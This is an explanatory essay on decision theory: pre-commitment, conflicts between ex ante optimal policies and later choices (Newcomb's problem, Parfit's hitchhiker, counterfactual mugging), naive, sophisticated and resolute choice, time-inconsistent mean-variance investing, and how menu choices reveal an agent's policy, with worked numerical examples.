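# Choosing among conflicting ex ante policies: pre-commitment and ties in decision theory

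## What is an ex ante policy, and when does it conflict with the best act at the time?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Usually the agent compares the acts available now and takes the best one given their possible results. It can also judge a whole plan before it knows which situations it will meet. The two judgements can conflict, because the best plan may require an act that looks like a mistake when the time comes. An agent that foresees this has a reason to pre-commit, which means fixing the later act while the plan still looks good. Some philosophers go further and hold that an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do, even if it never had the chance to bind itself. This general pre-commitment rule gives clear advice only if there is a best plan and, if several tie for best, they agree about the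 act in question.

### Policies and their value

Standard decision theory describes an agent by its credences, which are degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, and its utilities, which measure how much it values each possible outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser chooses an act with the highest expected utility. It learns by conditionalization, which means that after observing E, its credence in any claim equals its earlier credence in that claim given E.

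Where one choice leads to another, a decision tree shows the order of events. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, attaches to each choice point in the tree the agent's credences, its utilities and the acts open to it there. A policy is a function that assigns an act to every situation the agent might face, including situations that never come up; "plan" and "strategy" are other names for the same thing. To evaluate a policy ex ante is to evaluate it before the agent learns which situation it is in:

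EU(π) = Σ P(w : π) × u(w)

Here π is the policy, the sum runs over every possible course w of the world, u(w) is the utility of w, and P(w : π) is the agent's credence in w on the supposition that it follows π. Meacham uses the colon as a placeholder because decision theorists disagree about what kind of supposition belongs there. A policy with the highest EU is ex ante optimal, and there may be more than one. P and u always belong to a particular time or state of information, and together they are the standpoint of the evaluation.

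A simple example is a woman who decides in the evening how she will respond to the next day's weather forecast. She thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and the forecast is right 80% of the time whether the day turns out wet or dry. Carrying an umbrella is worth 7 to her in any weather. Going without one is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet day. She has four policies to choose from.

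| Policy | Ex ante expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always carry the umbrella | 7 |
| Never carry it | 5 |
| Carry it only if the forecast is for rain | 7.5 |
| Carry it only if the forecast is for dry weather | 4.5 |

The third policy is best. Now suppose she makes no plan and decides at breakfast. After a forecast of rain, her credence in rain is 0.8, so carrying the umbrella is worth 7 and leaving it is worth 2. After a dry forecast, her credence is 0.2, so carrying is worth 7 and leaving is worth 8. She therefore carries the umbrella after a forecast of rain and leaves it after a dry one, as the best policy prescribes.

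The best policy the night before matches the best act at breakfast because the value of each policy is half the value of her act after a forecast of rain plus half the value of her act after a dry forecast. The best policy therefore includes the best act after each forecast. Because she conditionalizes, her credences at breakfast are the same ones she used the night before to evaluate her act after that forecast. The same reasoning, worked backwards from the last choice, extends to any tree with finitely many choices, for every situation with positive probability. It assumes that she evaluates things at breakfast as she did the night before, apart from what she has learned from the forecast, and that the forecast doesn't depend on her policy.

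### When the agent's evaluation changes

Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and then sail home, but he knows that once he hears them he will want to steer towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), the paper that brought this problem into economics, opens with lines from that episode. It considers a consumer who has a stock of goods to spread over time and gives less weight to a satisfaction the further off it is. When she reconsiders later, she measures how far off each satisfaction is from the new date, so the plan that was best before is generally no longer best, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

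Suppose a person gives today's satisfactions a weight of 1, tomorrow's 0.5 and the next day's 0.4, and must choose between 10 units tomorrow and 15 units the day after. Today waiting looks better, by 6 to 5. Tomorrow the 10 units will be worth 10 and the 15 units only 7.5, so she will take the 10. Strotz proved that she avoids this conflict only if she discounts at a constant rate, so that the weight on a date t periods away is k to the power t. The relative weight of two dates then stays the same as they approach.

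An agent who foresees the conflict can choose the best plan among those it will actually follow, or it can pre-commit. Strotz counted penalties as well as irrevocable steps as pre-commitment. He admitted to pre-committing himself by taking his nine months' salary in twelve instalments, which meant giving up the interest. Strict binding leaves no later choice. Meacham models it as an extra act that takes the agent straight to the outcome of a chosen policy, and he distinguishes it from willpower, which resolute choice (keeping to a plan without binding) seems to require. Of the two, only the extra act helps an agent that maximises expected utility at every moment, because such an agent will not carry out a plan when the later act has a lower expected utility than some alternative.

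Forgetting and changes in values can cause conflict, as discounting does. Meacham describes an agent who has seen a coin land heads and knows she will have forgotten it by the time she can bet. She would now favour a policy of betting on heads, but her later credences will not support it. He also describes someone who cares about the happiness of all sentient beings but expects to end up caring only about money. Economists call changes of mind like these dynamic inconsistency, and Shefrin (2025) applies the term to procrastination and to people who plan which risks they will accept and then decide otherwise as events unfold.

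Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about bargaining, arrived at pre-commitment independently in 1956, for a different reason. A general who burns the bridges behind his army removes its line of retreat, and an enemy who sees this has more cause to believe that the army will fight. This can work even if the general's values stay the same, because he gains from how the enemy responds to what he is going to do.

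### When someone predicts the policy

Schelling's general has to burn the bridges where the enemy can see them. If the other party can tell without such a display what an agent would do, the policy itself affects what the agent will face, and the second assumption behind the umbrella example fails. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) represents this with a dependence function, which maps the agent's policy to the behaviour of each part of the environment that tracks the policy, such as a predictor or a psychological twin.

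What an agent should do in such cases depends on how it fills in the placeholder in the formula. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the agent's ordinary conditional credence in w given the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds constant everything the act cannot influence and counts only the act's causal effects. The theories differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a kind of case in which a common cause produces both a medical condition and an attractive habit. Under EDT, the habit counts as worse because it is evidence of the condition, but CDT permits it because giving it up would not improve anyone's health.

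Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has the same structure. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take both. The predictor has already made the prediction when the agent chooses. CDT recommends taking both boxes, since the transparent box adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a predictor who is right 99% of the time, which under EDT makes one-boxing worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. One-boxing is still the better policy with a predictor who is right 75% of the time, where Cooper and colleagues value it at $750,000 and two-boxing at $251,000. Of the two theories, only CDT conflicts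 with that policy at the time of choice.

The same conflict arises for EDT when both boxes are transparent. In the version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the predictor puts a million dollars in one box if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it there, will take only that box. An agent who sees the million can take that box alone or take both and get $1,001,000. The agent's choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains, so EDT recommends taking both, as CDT does. But a reliable predictor foresees this, so agents who follow either theory usually find the box empty and get $1,000, while agents whose policy is to leave the $1,000 get the million.

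Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has a more natural setting. A traveller is stranded in the desert without money. A driver who reads character very well will take him to town only if he expects the traveller to pay him on arrival. Suppose rescue is worth 1,000,000 and the fare costs 1,000. The policy of paying yields 999,000, and the policy of not paying yields 0 because the driver leaves the traveller in the desert. Once in town, though, the traveller is safe whatever he does, and under both CDT and EDT he should keep his money. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats this problem as equivalent to the transparent boxes, and with these numbers, adding 1,000 to each of the hitchhiker's payoffs gives the payoffs of the box problem. The problems still differ in that a traveller left in the desert has no further choice, while an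 agent with an empty box can still take or leave the $1,000.

In the fourth case, the agent pays and gets nothing, whereas the hitchhiker who pays has already been rescued. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines a perfectly honest predictor, Omega, who tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. But once the coin has landed tails and Omega has explained the deal, which will never be repeated, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing.

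### What each agent would have bound itself to do

In all four cases, an agent of either kind would have chosen the better policy if it could have bound itself early enough. The two theories differ on what counts as early enough. The values in the table are for a predictor who makes no mistakes.

| Case | Better policy against the alternative | Act at the time | CDT would bind itself | EDT would bind itself |
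|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box: 1,000,000 against 1,000 | CDT both boxes, EDT one | to one box, before the prediction | to one box, at any time before choosing |
| Transparent boxes | One box on seeing the million: 1,000,000 against 1,000 | Both theories: both boxes | to one box, before the prediction | to one box, before seeing the contents |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay: 999,000 against 0 | Both theories: refuse | to pay, before the driver judges him | to pay, before learning whether the driver will help |
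| Counterfactual mugging | Pay: 4,950 against 0 | Both theories: refuse | to pay, before Omega examines the agent | to pay, before learning how the coin fell |

A CDT agent benefits from binding itself only before the prediction is made, because the binding has to cause a favorable prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two offers to a CDT agent. One would bind it to take a single box before the predictor makes her prediction. The other would bind it to give up smoking in a world where a lesion causes both cancer and the love of smoking. The agent accepts the first and turns down the second, which would do nothing for its health. For the same reason, Meacham's CDT agent, whose predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, can never benefit from binding itself to one box. In counterfactual mugging, according to the entry on updateless decision theory at the web forum LessWrong,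 a CDT agent would agree to pay if asked before Omega makes its copy of the agent, but would refuse if asked afterwards, even with the coin still hidden. An EDT agent has longer to bind itself, because it treats its own binding as evidence about the prediction until it sees what the prediction led to.

Causal decision theory (CDT) can approve of cultivating a disposition to one-box and still hold that one-boxing is irrational, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. It is less clear how much cultivation counts as pre-commitment. In another LessWrong entry, Chris_Leong separates the requirement that the predictor be able to detect the commitment from the requirement that the agent follow through. A sincere private decision might meet both.

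The verdicts in the table also depend on the agent being sure it is the real chooser. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent, and the agent assigns probability one half to being the simulation. Cooper and colleagues calculate that CDT then favours one-boxing by $499,500, because one-boxing in the simulation causes the predictor to fill the box. The usual versions of the four cases exclude this possibility.

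Nesov's agent could not bind itself beforehand, because it first heard of the game after the coin had landed. Cohesive decision theory and updateless decision theory (UDT) are meant to handle such cases by having the agent act on the policy that was best by its initial beliefs. But this rule can fail to single out an act in four ways.

Different standpoints may favour different policies. A CDT agent that judges counterfactual mugging before Omega examines it prefers to pay, but an hour later it prefers to refuse. Policies may also tie when judged from a single standpoint. If carrying the umbrella had been worth 8 instead of 7, always carrying it and following the forecast would both have been worth exactly 8, yet the two policies differ over what to do after a dry forecast. Some policies may also be incomparable. Someone choosing between music and medicine as a life may think neither better,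 and still think so after a small rise in the musician's pay, whereas a small rise would have settled a tie. Finally, other agents have commitments of their own. If each of two bargainers would do best by committing first to demand the larger share, and both do so, they reach no agreement.

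## How can an agent respond when its plan and its later preference disagree?

An agent whose best plan conflicts with its later preference can decide afresh at each step, plan around the choices it expects to make later, or carry out the original plan anyway. Decision theorists call these naive, sophisticated and resolute choice.

### The procedures on a decision tree

At each choice point, a naive agent compares every policy available from there and takes the first act of the one it currently prefers. It therefore keeps to its original policy only as long as it still prefers that policy. Strotz called a consumer of this kind a spendthrift. Such a consumer resolves to start saving next month, then makes the same resolution again when next month comes.

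A sophisticated agent works backward from the end of the decision tree. At each of the last choice points, it works out which act it will prefer once it is there and rules out the others. It then moves back a step and compares the acts available there, given the later choices it now expects, repeating this until it reaches the present. Strotz called this consistent planning. The agent also needs a rule for points where it expects to be indifferent, and Siniscalchi (2010) states this rule as a separate axiom in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*.

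Like a naive agent, a resolute agent compares all the policies at the start, but it then carries out the best one, even if that means doing something it would reject if it were deciding afresh.

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond illustrated the difference between naive and sophisticated choice with a potential drug addict. The man would most like to try a drug and then stop, would next prefer never to try it, and least wants to become addicted. But once he has tried the drug, he will prefer to keep taking it. If he is naive, he tries it, intending to stop, and becomes addicted. If he is sophisticated, he foresees that he would not stop, so he abstains. Only a resolute man tries the drug and then stops, which is the outcome he most wanted at the start.

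The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Much of his argument concerns a principle he called separability, which requires an agent to choose at any point in a decision tree as it would if the tree began there. A sophisticated agent obeys this principle, so its earlier plan has no influence on its later choice, and it has to take that choice as given when it plans. A resolute agent gives up separability and lets the plan it adopted guide its later choices. Strotz had taken the opposite view, that it is irrational to keep to a plan only because it was once the best.

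McClennen also raised the possibility that an agent that never made a resolution might be guided by what it would have resolved if it had thought about the matter earlier. This is close to the general pre-commitment rule, and it needs a stronger defence than resolute choice does, because the agent has no actual decision to keep to.

### A worked example

An investor values any prospect at its mean minus 0.025 times its variance, which is the average squared distance of the payoffs from their mean. She is about to toss a fair coin. On tails she gets 0. On heads she chooses between a certain 10 and a gamble with equal chances of 20 and 4. Her tastes won't change, and nobody is predicting what she will do.

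| | Mean | Variance | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss: plan to take the 10 | 5 | 25 | 4.375 |
| Before the toss: plan to take the gamble | 6 | 68 | 4.30 |
| After heads: the 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After heads: the gamble | 12 | 64 | 10.4 |

Before the toss she prefers the safe plan, but after heads she prefers the gamble. If she is naive, she plans to take the 10 and then, if the coin lands heads, takes the gamble. She thought her position was worth 4.375, but by her earlier standard the policy she follows was worth only 4.30. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and values her position at 4.30 from the start, but she has no earlier choice that would let her avoid it, so she takes the gamble too. If she is resolute, she takes the 10 as planned.

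The naive and sophisticated investors act differently when given a choice before the toss. Suppose someone offers to buy the whole prospect for 4.35. The naive investor refuses because she thinks it is worth 4.375, then takes the gamble after heads. The sophisticated investor sells because she values the prospect at only 4.30. The resolute investor also refuses to sell, but she takes the 10 after heads.

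A device that removed the gamble from the sophisticated investor's options would raise the value of her position from 4.30 to 4.375. A fixed fee lowers the mean by its own amount and leaves the variance unchanged, so she would pay up to 0.075 for the device. Neither the naive nor the resolute investor would pay anything, because both expect to take the 10, though only the resolute investor will. Siniscalchi uses comparisons of this kind to define sophistication. The sophisticated investor is indifferent between a tree that gives her a free choice after heads and one that offers only the gamble, but she prefers a tree that offers only the 10.

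After heads, the investor who bound herself would pay up to 0.4 to be free again. A dealer could exploit the same change of mind in a naive investor. Suppose she holds a contract that will give her the gamble on heads. Before the toss, she pays 0.05 to exchange it for one that gives her 10 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she pays another 0.3 to change back. She then has her original contract and is 0.35 poorer. If it lands tails, she gets 0 under either contract and has lost the 0.05.

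### Resolve without a device

The resolute investor and the investor who bound herself both end up with the 10, but only the resolute one could have taken the gamble. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou argues that if rational agents can be resolute, paying for a commitment device may be needlessly roundabout, and agents might need such devices only to make up for an irrational lack of resolve.

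Andreou also points out that a suitable pre-commitment device may be difficult to identify or obtain, and that a procrastinator can put off arranging it just as he puts off the task. Strotz thought pre-commitment would be more common if people were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Since they aren't, they will often pay to keep their options open instead of binding themselves. A resolute agent keeps its options open without paying, but it has to judge when a surprise is a good enough reason to abandon the plan.

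### Why solving one step at a time fails

The usual way to solve a problem with many steps relies on a principle from the 1950s by the mathematician Richard Bellman, which says that if a policy is optimal, the part that remains at any later point is optimal from that point on. An agent can then find the best policy by working backwards from the last choice, as the woman with the umbrella could. If the investor works backwards, she chooses the gamble after heads and so misses the plan she prefers before the toss.

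Her valuation can be rewritten to show where the principle breaks down. With X for the payoff and E for its expected value:

value = E[X − 0.025X²] + 0.025 × (E[X])²

The first term is an ordinary expectation, so its value before the toss is the average of its values after heads and after tails. The second term squares an expectation, and the average of two squares is generally not the square of the average. Under the risky plan, the expected payoff is 12 after heads and 0 after tails. Their squares average 72, but the square of their average is 36. Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, list such a term as one of two reasons why Bellman's principle can fail. The other is an objective that depends on the agent's current state, such as its present wealth, and so changes with it.

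The variance before the toss also has two parts: the average variance that will remain after the toss, and the variance between the expected payoffs on heads and on tails. Choosing the gamble over the 10 raises the investor's valuation after heads by 0.4. Before the toss, that gain counts for 0.2 because heads has a probability of one half. But the gamble also raises the expected payoff on heads from 10 to 12, further from the 0 on tails. This increases the variance between heads and tails from 25 to 36, which lowers her valuation by 0.275. Her valuation before the toss therefore falls by 0.075, exactly the amount she would pay for binding. Once the coin has landed heads, the variance between heads and tails no longer lowers her valuation, because tails is no longer possible.

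### Pre-commitment and equilibrium strategies

An investor who trades continuously faces the coin-toss problem at every moment. The slides for *A Theory of Time Inconsistent Optimal Control* (Björk and Murgoci, 2008) list three possible responses: dismiss the problem as silly, solve it from time zero and ignore that the solution will later stop looking optimal, or treat it as a game. Dismissing the problem has some merit, at least if it is meant as a guide to rational choice. The investor in the example would turn down a free 50% chance of winning 100, because its mean is 50 and she subtracts 62.5 for its variance.

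Control theorists, who study how to steer a system over time, call the solution from time zero the pre-commitment strategy. In *Here, there and everywhere* (2026), a pre-committed agent computes an optimum at time 0 and follows it whatever its later incentives. *Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences* (2025) says that a shareholder needs either self-control or a commitment device to do this. The term therefore covers both the resolute agent and the agent that has bound itself. The mathematics is the same for both because it describes only the strategy, not what keeps the agent to it.

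The game formalizes sophisticated choice by having a separate player for each moment, who controls only what the investor does then. A strategy is an equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from it when all the later players follow it. Strotz had already compared a person over time to a family of brothers. The eldest controls the income from an estate for a year and then dies, and the next brother takes over. Knowing this, the eldest can set up an irrevocable trust or be especially generous now to the brothers his successor will neglect.

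In continuous time, what an investor does at a single instant has no effect on her wealth, so Björk and colleagues let a player depart from the strategy for a short interval of length h and divide the resulting gain by h. The strategy is an equilibrium if that rate of gain is never positive in the limit as h shrinks to zero.

In the coin toss, the pre-commitment strategy is to take the 10, and the equilibrium strategy is to gamble. For continuous trading, *Mixed Equilibrium Solution of Time-Inconsistent Stochastic LQ Problem* (2018) credits Zhou and Li with the first explicit pre-commitment solution. Basak and Chabakauri (2010) then derived the time-consistent solution in *Dynamic mean-variance asset allocation*. They contrasted it with earlier work, which had found only myopic or pre-commitment solutions.

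Suppose an investor has 100 to invest for a year and the same dislike of variance as before. Cash earns no interest, and a risky asset has an expected return of 4% a year and a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return) of 20%. Under the equilibrium formula that Björk and Murgoci derive, she always keeps 20 in the risky asset, whatever she has gained or lost. Under the pre-commitment strategy, she sets a target of about 120.8 for her final wealth at the start and doesn't change it. With these numbers, she holds an amount in the risky asset equal to the gap between her current wealth and that target. A naive investor works out a new pre-commitment strategy at every moment and follows it only for that moment, so her target moves with her wealth.

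| Amount in the risky asset | At the start | After six months and a gain of 5 | After six months and a loss of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 20.8 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| Equilibrium | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pre-commitment | 20.8 | 15.8 | 25.8 |

The investor who has lost 5 is the most likely to want to abandon the pre-commitment strategy, which requires her to hold 25.8 when she would hold only 20.4 if she solved the problem again. *Equilibria for Time-inconsistent Regular-singular Control Problems with Non-exponential Discount* (2026) calls it "behaviorally untenable" to insist on a strategy that a future self would find suboptimal, and looks for equilibria instead. This is a reasonable assumption about an investor with no commitment device and little resolve, but the paper uses it to justify its method and does not test it.

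Sophistication doesn't guarantee a single answer either. Control theorists use more than one definition of equilibrium, and Björk and colleagues note that a problem may have several equilibria. They also prove that every problem of this kind has the same solution as some ordinary problem that obeys Bellman's principle. For the mean-variance investor, the ordinary problem is to maximise expected final wealth minus a penalty for risk at the moment she takes it. An observer could not tell from her trades alone which of the two objectives she had.

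### Should risks that are over still count?

The same conflict can arise without mean-variance preferences. Siniscalchi describes an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the rest are blue or green in an unknown proportion. The agent judges an option by its expected payoff under the least favourable proportion. If the ball drawn is green, the agent receives 1 whatever it has chosen. It can take a safe option that pays ½ if the ball is amber or blue. Or it can wait to hear whether the ball is green and, if it isn't, bet on amber or on blue for a prize of 1.

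Beforehand, the plan of betting on blue is worth ⅔, because 60 of the 90 balls are blue or green. The safe option is worth ½, and the plan of betting on amber is worth only ⅓. But once the agent hears that the ball is not green, it prefers to bet on amber, since there may be no blue balls. A naive agent waits, intending to bet on blue, and then bets on amber, a policy worth ⅓. A sophisticated agent takes the safe option for ½, and a resolute agent bets on blue as planned, for ⅔. Daniel Ellsberg reported that preferences like these were typical when he asked people about such bets.

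Hammond argued in 1988 that only an agent that maximises expected utility can avoid these conflicts in every tree. His argument assumes consequentialism, which here means that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. In the urn example, this implies that the payoff on green should make no difference once the agent knows the ball isn't green. The economist Mark Machina rejected that assumption in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). In his view, an agent consumes a risk by bearing it, but that doesn't make the risk irrelevant to the agent's preferences.

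Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She replies that he has had his chance. Her preferences haven't changed, and one fair toss was enough to satisfy them.

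If the investor reasons in this way after heads, she keeps comparing whole plans, including the 0 she would have received on tails. The comparison is still 4.375 against 4.30, so she prefers the 10. She doesn't need to be resolute, because she no longer prefers the gamble.

The obvious reply to Machina is that past possibilities should not matter. A second investor might have the same attitude to risk, have also tossed heads, and have the same choice between the 10 and the gamble, but would have received 10 on tails. Her safe plan was worth 10 and her risky plan 10.175, so on Machina's view she should take the gamble while the first investor takes the 10. With these numbers, the advice switches from the 10 to the gamble when the payoff on tails passes 3. Yet tails didn't happen to either investor, and both now face the same possible outcomes.

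The mother's case only partly answers this. Plausibly, a treat won in a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat won after the loser has demanded a second toss. If so, a consequentialist can accept that the first toss matters, because it affects how fair the result is now. The investor, however, gets only money, and a payoff of 10 is the same payoff whatever tails would have paid. To defend her choice, Machina needs the stronger claim that a payoff's value can depend on what the agent would have received if things had gone differently. The investor accepts this claim before the toss, when she counts the spread between heads and tails as a disadvantage. An expected-utility maximiser never accepts it, and so doesn't face this conflict.

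## How can we tell which policy an agent is following?

An observer sees what an agent does in the situations that come up, but not what its policy prescribes for the others. The woman with the umbrella has four possible policies. If she leaves it at home after a dry forecast, she may be following the best one, or she may be following the policy of never carrying it. With k acts available in each of n situations, there are kⁿ policies, and kⁿ⁻¹ of them are consistent with any one observed act. Her case is fairly easy, because an observer can wait for a forecast of rain. But an observer never sees whether a hitchhiker left in the desert would have paid the driver, or that a sophisticated man who never tries the drug would have been unable to stop.

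Different ways of choosing can also lead to the same act. The naive and sophisticated investors both gamble after heads, and after tails no investor has a choice to make.

An observer could try to infer an agent's later choices from the plans she prefers beforehand. If the investor prefers the safe plan before the toss, the observer would conclude that she will prefer the 10 after heads. Siniscalchi points out that this inference assumes the agent's preferences are consistent over time. The investor's are not, so the observer's conclusion is wrong. Economists have made more progress by asking agents to choose which options they will have later.

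### Choosing a menu before choosing a meal

In this literature, a menu is a set of options from which a person will later pick one. Someone who knows her future tastes and expects no trouble acting on them values a menu as much as its best item. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who never prefer a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it, but who may strictly prefer a menu of two dishes to either dish alone. He showed the conditions under which an observer can treat such a person as unsure of her future tastes.

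Suppose a diner thinks she is equally likely to want steak or salad this evening. The dish she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other dish 2. A menu with only one of the dishes is worth 6, and a menu with both is worth 10.

These values don't reveal how likely she thinks each mood is. Suppose instead that she gives the steak mood a probability of 0.8, and that in this mood steak is worth 6.25 and salad 1.25. In the salad mood, salad is worth 25 and steak 5. The three menus are again worth 6, 6 and 10. In *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, Sadowski (2009) notes that, for this reason, earlier theories of menu choice cannot separate tastes from beliefs, and lets the choice of menu depend on information the person receives before choosing.

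A person who strictly prefers the smaller menu has what economists call a preference for commitment. In the main example of Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, a woman decides in the morning where to have lunch. She would rather eat a vegetarian dish than a hamburger, but she knows she will crave the hamburger at lunchtime. Gul and Pesendorfer give the value of a menu A as

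U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over the items in A. The function u measures how good an item is when it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. At lunch she picks the item with the highest u + v. Self-control costs her the difference between v for the most tempting item and v for the item she picks. On a menu with one item, the two v terms cancel and leave u.

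Let u be 10 for the vegetarian dish and 4 for the hamburger, and let v be 0 for the vegetarian dish.

| v for the hamburger | Vegetarian only | Both | Hamburger only | What she eats when both are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 | The vegetarian dish, without effort |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 | The vegetarian dish, with effort |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | The hamburger |

The observer needs to know how the agent ranks all three menus. If the agent prefers the vegetarian restaurant to one that serves both dishes, she expects the hamburger to tempt her. If she also prefers the restaurant with both to one that serves only hamburgers, she expects to resist.

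When she values the full menu at 10, the observer learns much less. She may feel no craving, she may be naive and not foresee her craving, or she may be resolute, foreseeing it but expecting to keep to her plan without effort. Her order at lunch shows only whether she is naive, since only then does she choose the hamburger. So a demand for commitment is evidence that someone foresees a conflict, but we can't safely infer from the lack of such a demand that there is no conflict.

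Gul and Pesendorfer also assume that if one menu is at least as good as another, combining them produces a menu worth no more than the better one and no less than the worse one. Kreps's diner violates this condition because she values a menu with both steak and salad above a menu with only one of them. People can be tempted and unsure of their tastes at the same time. If temptation lowers the value of the full menu by 3 and the chance of having a good reason to want the hamburger raises it by 3, the menu is worth 10 again and neither effect is visible. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation might be random, or might increase as a menu grows, but they exclude both possibilities to stay close to the standard model.

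A single choice between menus also doesn't show whether the woman has a strict preference or is indifferent and just picked one. The observer can find out by offering her a small sum to take the full menu. If she is indifferent, she accepts any sum, however small. If v for the hamburger is 3, she refuses any sum worth less than 3 to her. One refusal establishes a strict preference, but an acceptance only limits how strong the preference can be, since someone who accepts 50 cents might have refused 20 cents. The test assumes that she can rank the two menus and isn't answering at random.

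### From a ranking of trees to later preferences

A decision tree is like a menu whose items can lead to chance events and then to further menus, so an observer can offer people choices between trees as well. Siniscalchi uses the agent's single initial ranking of trees to derive what the agent will prefer at each later point.

The coin toss can illustrate the method. Before the toss, an observer asks the sophisticated investor to value three trees that all pay 0 on tails. On heads, the first tree gives her a sure sum, the second gives her the gamble between 20 and 4, and the third lets her choose between them. The observer repeats the questions with different sure sums.

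| Sure sum on heads | Value of the sure sum alone | Value of the gamble alone | Value of a free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.375 | 4.30 | 4.30 |
| 10.2 | 4.45 | 4.30 | 4.30 |
| 10.6 | 4.60 | 4.30 | 4.60 |
| 10.8 | 4.67 | 4.30 | 4.67 |

When the sure sum is below 10.4, she values a free choice between it and the gamble exactly as much as the gamble alone, so she must expect to gamble. When the sum is above 10.4, she values the choice as much as the sum alone, so she must expect to take the money. The observer therefore learns before the coin toss that, after heads, the gamble will be worth 10.4 to her and she will prefer it to the sure 10.

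With a sure sum of 10, one row of the table would have been enough, because she values the safe plan and the risky plan differently. If the two plans had been worth the same to her before the toss, a free choice between them would have had that value too, whichever she was going to take. Siniscalchi varies a sure prize to deal with such ties. In his definition, an agent expects to prefer option A to option B if there is some prize such that she expects to choose any better prize over B, and to choose A over any worse prize.

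Siniscalchi proves that the preferences derived in this way are the agent's actual later preferences, given four assumptions. The agent must rank sure prizes the same way at all times, never value a tree above its best outcome or below its worst, and have no sudden jumps in its preferences as a prize changes. It must also correctly foresee what it will do when it has to choose between a sure prize and something else.

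The naive investor violates the assumption of correct foresight. She values a free choice at whichever plan looks better before the toss, so her answers switch at a sure sum of about 9.8. The observer would wrongly conclude that she will take the 10. The resolute investor gives the same answers and does take the 10. The ranking directly reveals how the agent expects to behave, and Siniscalchi accepts that real people may not foresee their behavior correctly.

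The price an agent will pay for information can also show that it expects to depart from its best plan. In an example from Siniscalchi, an agent bets on one of two results after seeing a signal. Suppose the prize is 100 and the signal is right 80% of the time. The agent doesn't know how likely each result is, and it judges every option by the least favourable probabilities. If it bets without the signal, its chance of winning may be as low as 10%. Following the signal wins 80% of the time. But once the signal has arrived, the agent can't rule out that this signal is certain to be wrong, so it bets the other way and wins only 20% of the time. A sophisticated agent foresees this, so it would pay up to 70 for the signal if it could bind itself to follow the signal, but only up to 10 if it couldn't.

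### Trees that leave nothing to choose

Two of the investor's three trees leave her no choice after the toss. *The ‘Sure-Thing Principle’ and the Optimality of Consistent Plans* (Grant, Roorda and Yang, 2022) calls these sole-option trees. An agent's expectations about its own later choices cannot affect how it ranks such trees, so the ranking shows directly which policies it prefers ex ante.

Their example is an investor who will build either a wind farm or a small nuclear reactor, and who can wait for the result of a presidential election before she decides. A Republican or a Democrat will win, so she has four policies. Suppose she ranks the four sole-option trees in this order, with no ties:

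1. Wind farm whoever wins
2. Reactor if the Republican wins, wind farm if the Democrat wins
3. Reactor whoever wins
4. Wind farm if the Republican wins, reactor if the Democrat wins

An agent's behaviour is ex ante optimal if, in every tree, the policy she follows ranks at least as high as every other policy available in that tree. So in this tree, she must build the wind farm no matter who wins.

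The election will have only one result, so an observer will see only half of the agent's policy. If the agent is sophisticated, though, she values a free choice exactly as highly as the policy she is going to follow, so the observer can look for the sole-option tree that she considers just as good as a free choice. If that tree has a reactor after a Republican win and a wind farm after a Democratic win, the observer knows what she would do after either result, and also that her behaviour isn't ex ante optimal. This wouldn't work if two of the policies tied, because both might match the free choice in value while requiring different acts.

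Checking a policy against every alternative soon becomes laborious. With three projects and five possible results, each policy has 242 rivals. Grant and colleagues identify a condition, which they call decomposability, under which ten comparisons are enough. It requires that if a policy can't be improved by switching to another act in one event alone, or outside that event alone, then switching everywhere doesn't improve it either. Some rankings violate this condition. Suppose the investor ranks building the wind farm whoever wins first, building the reactor whoever wins second, and the two mixed policies last. Then no change to a single branch would improve on always building the reactor, even though always building the wind farm is better.

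### Do people keep to their plans?

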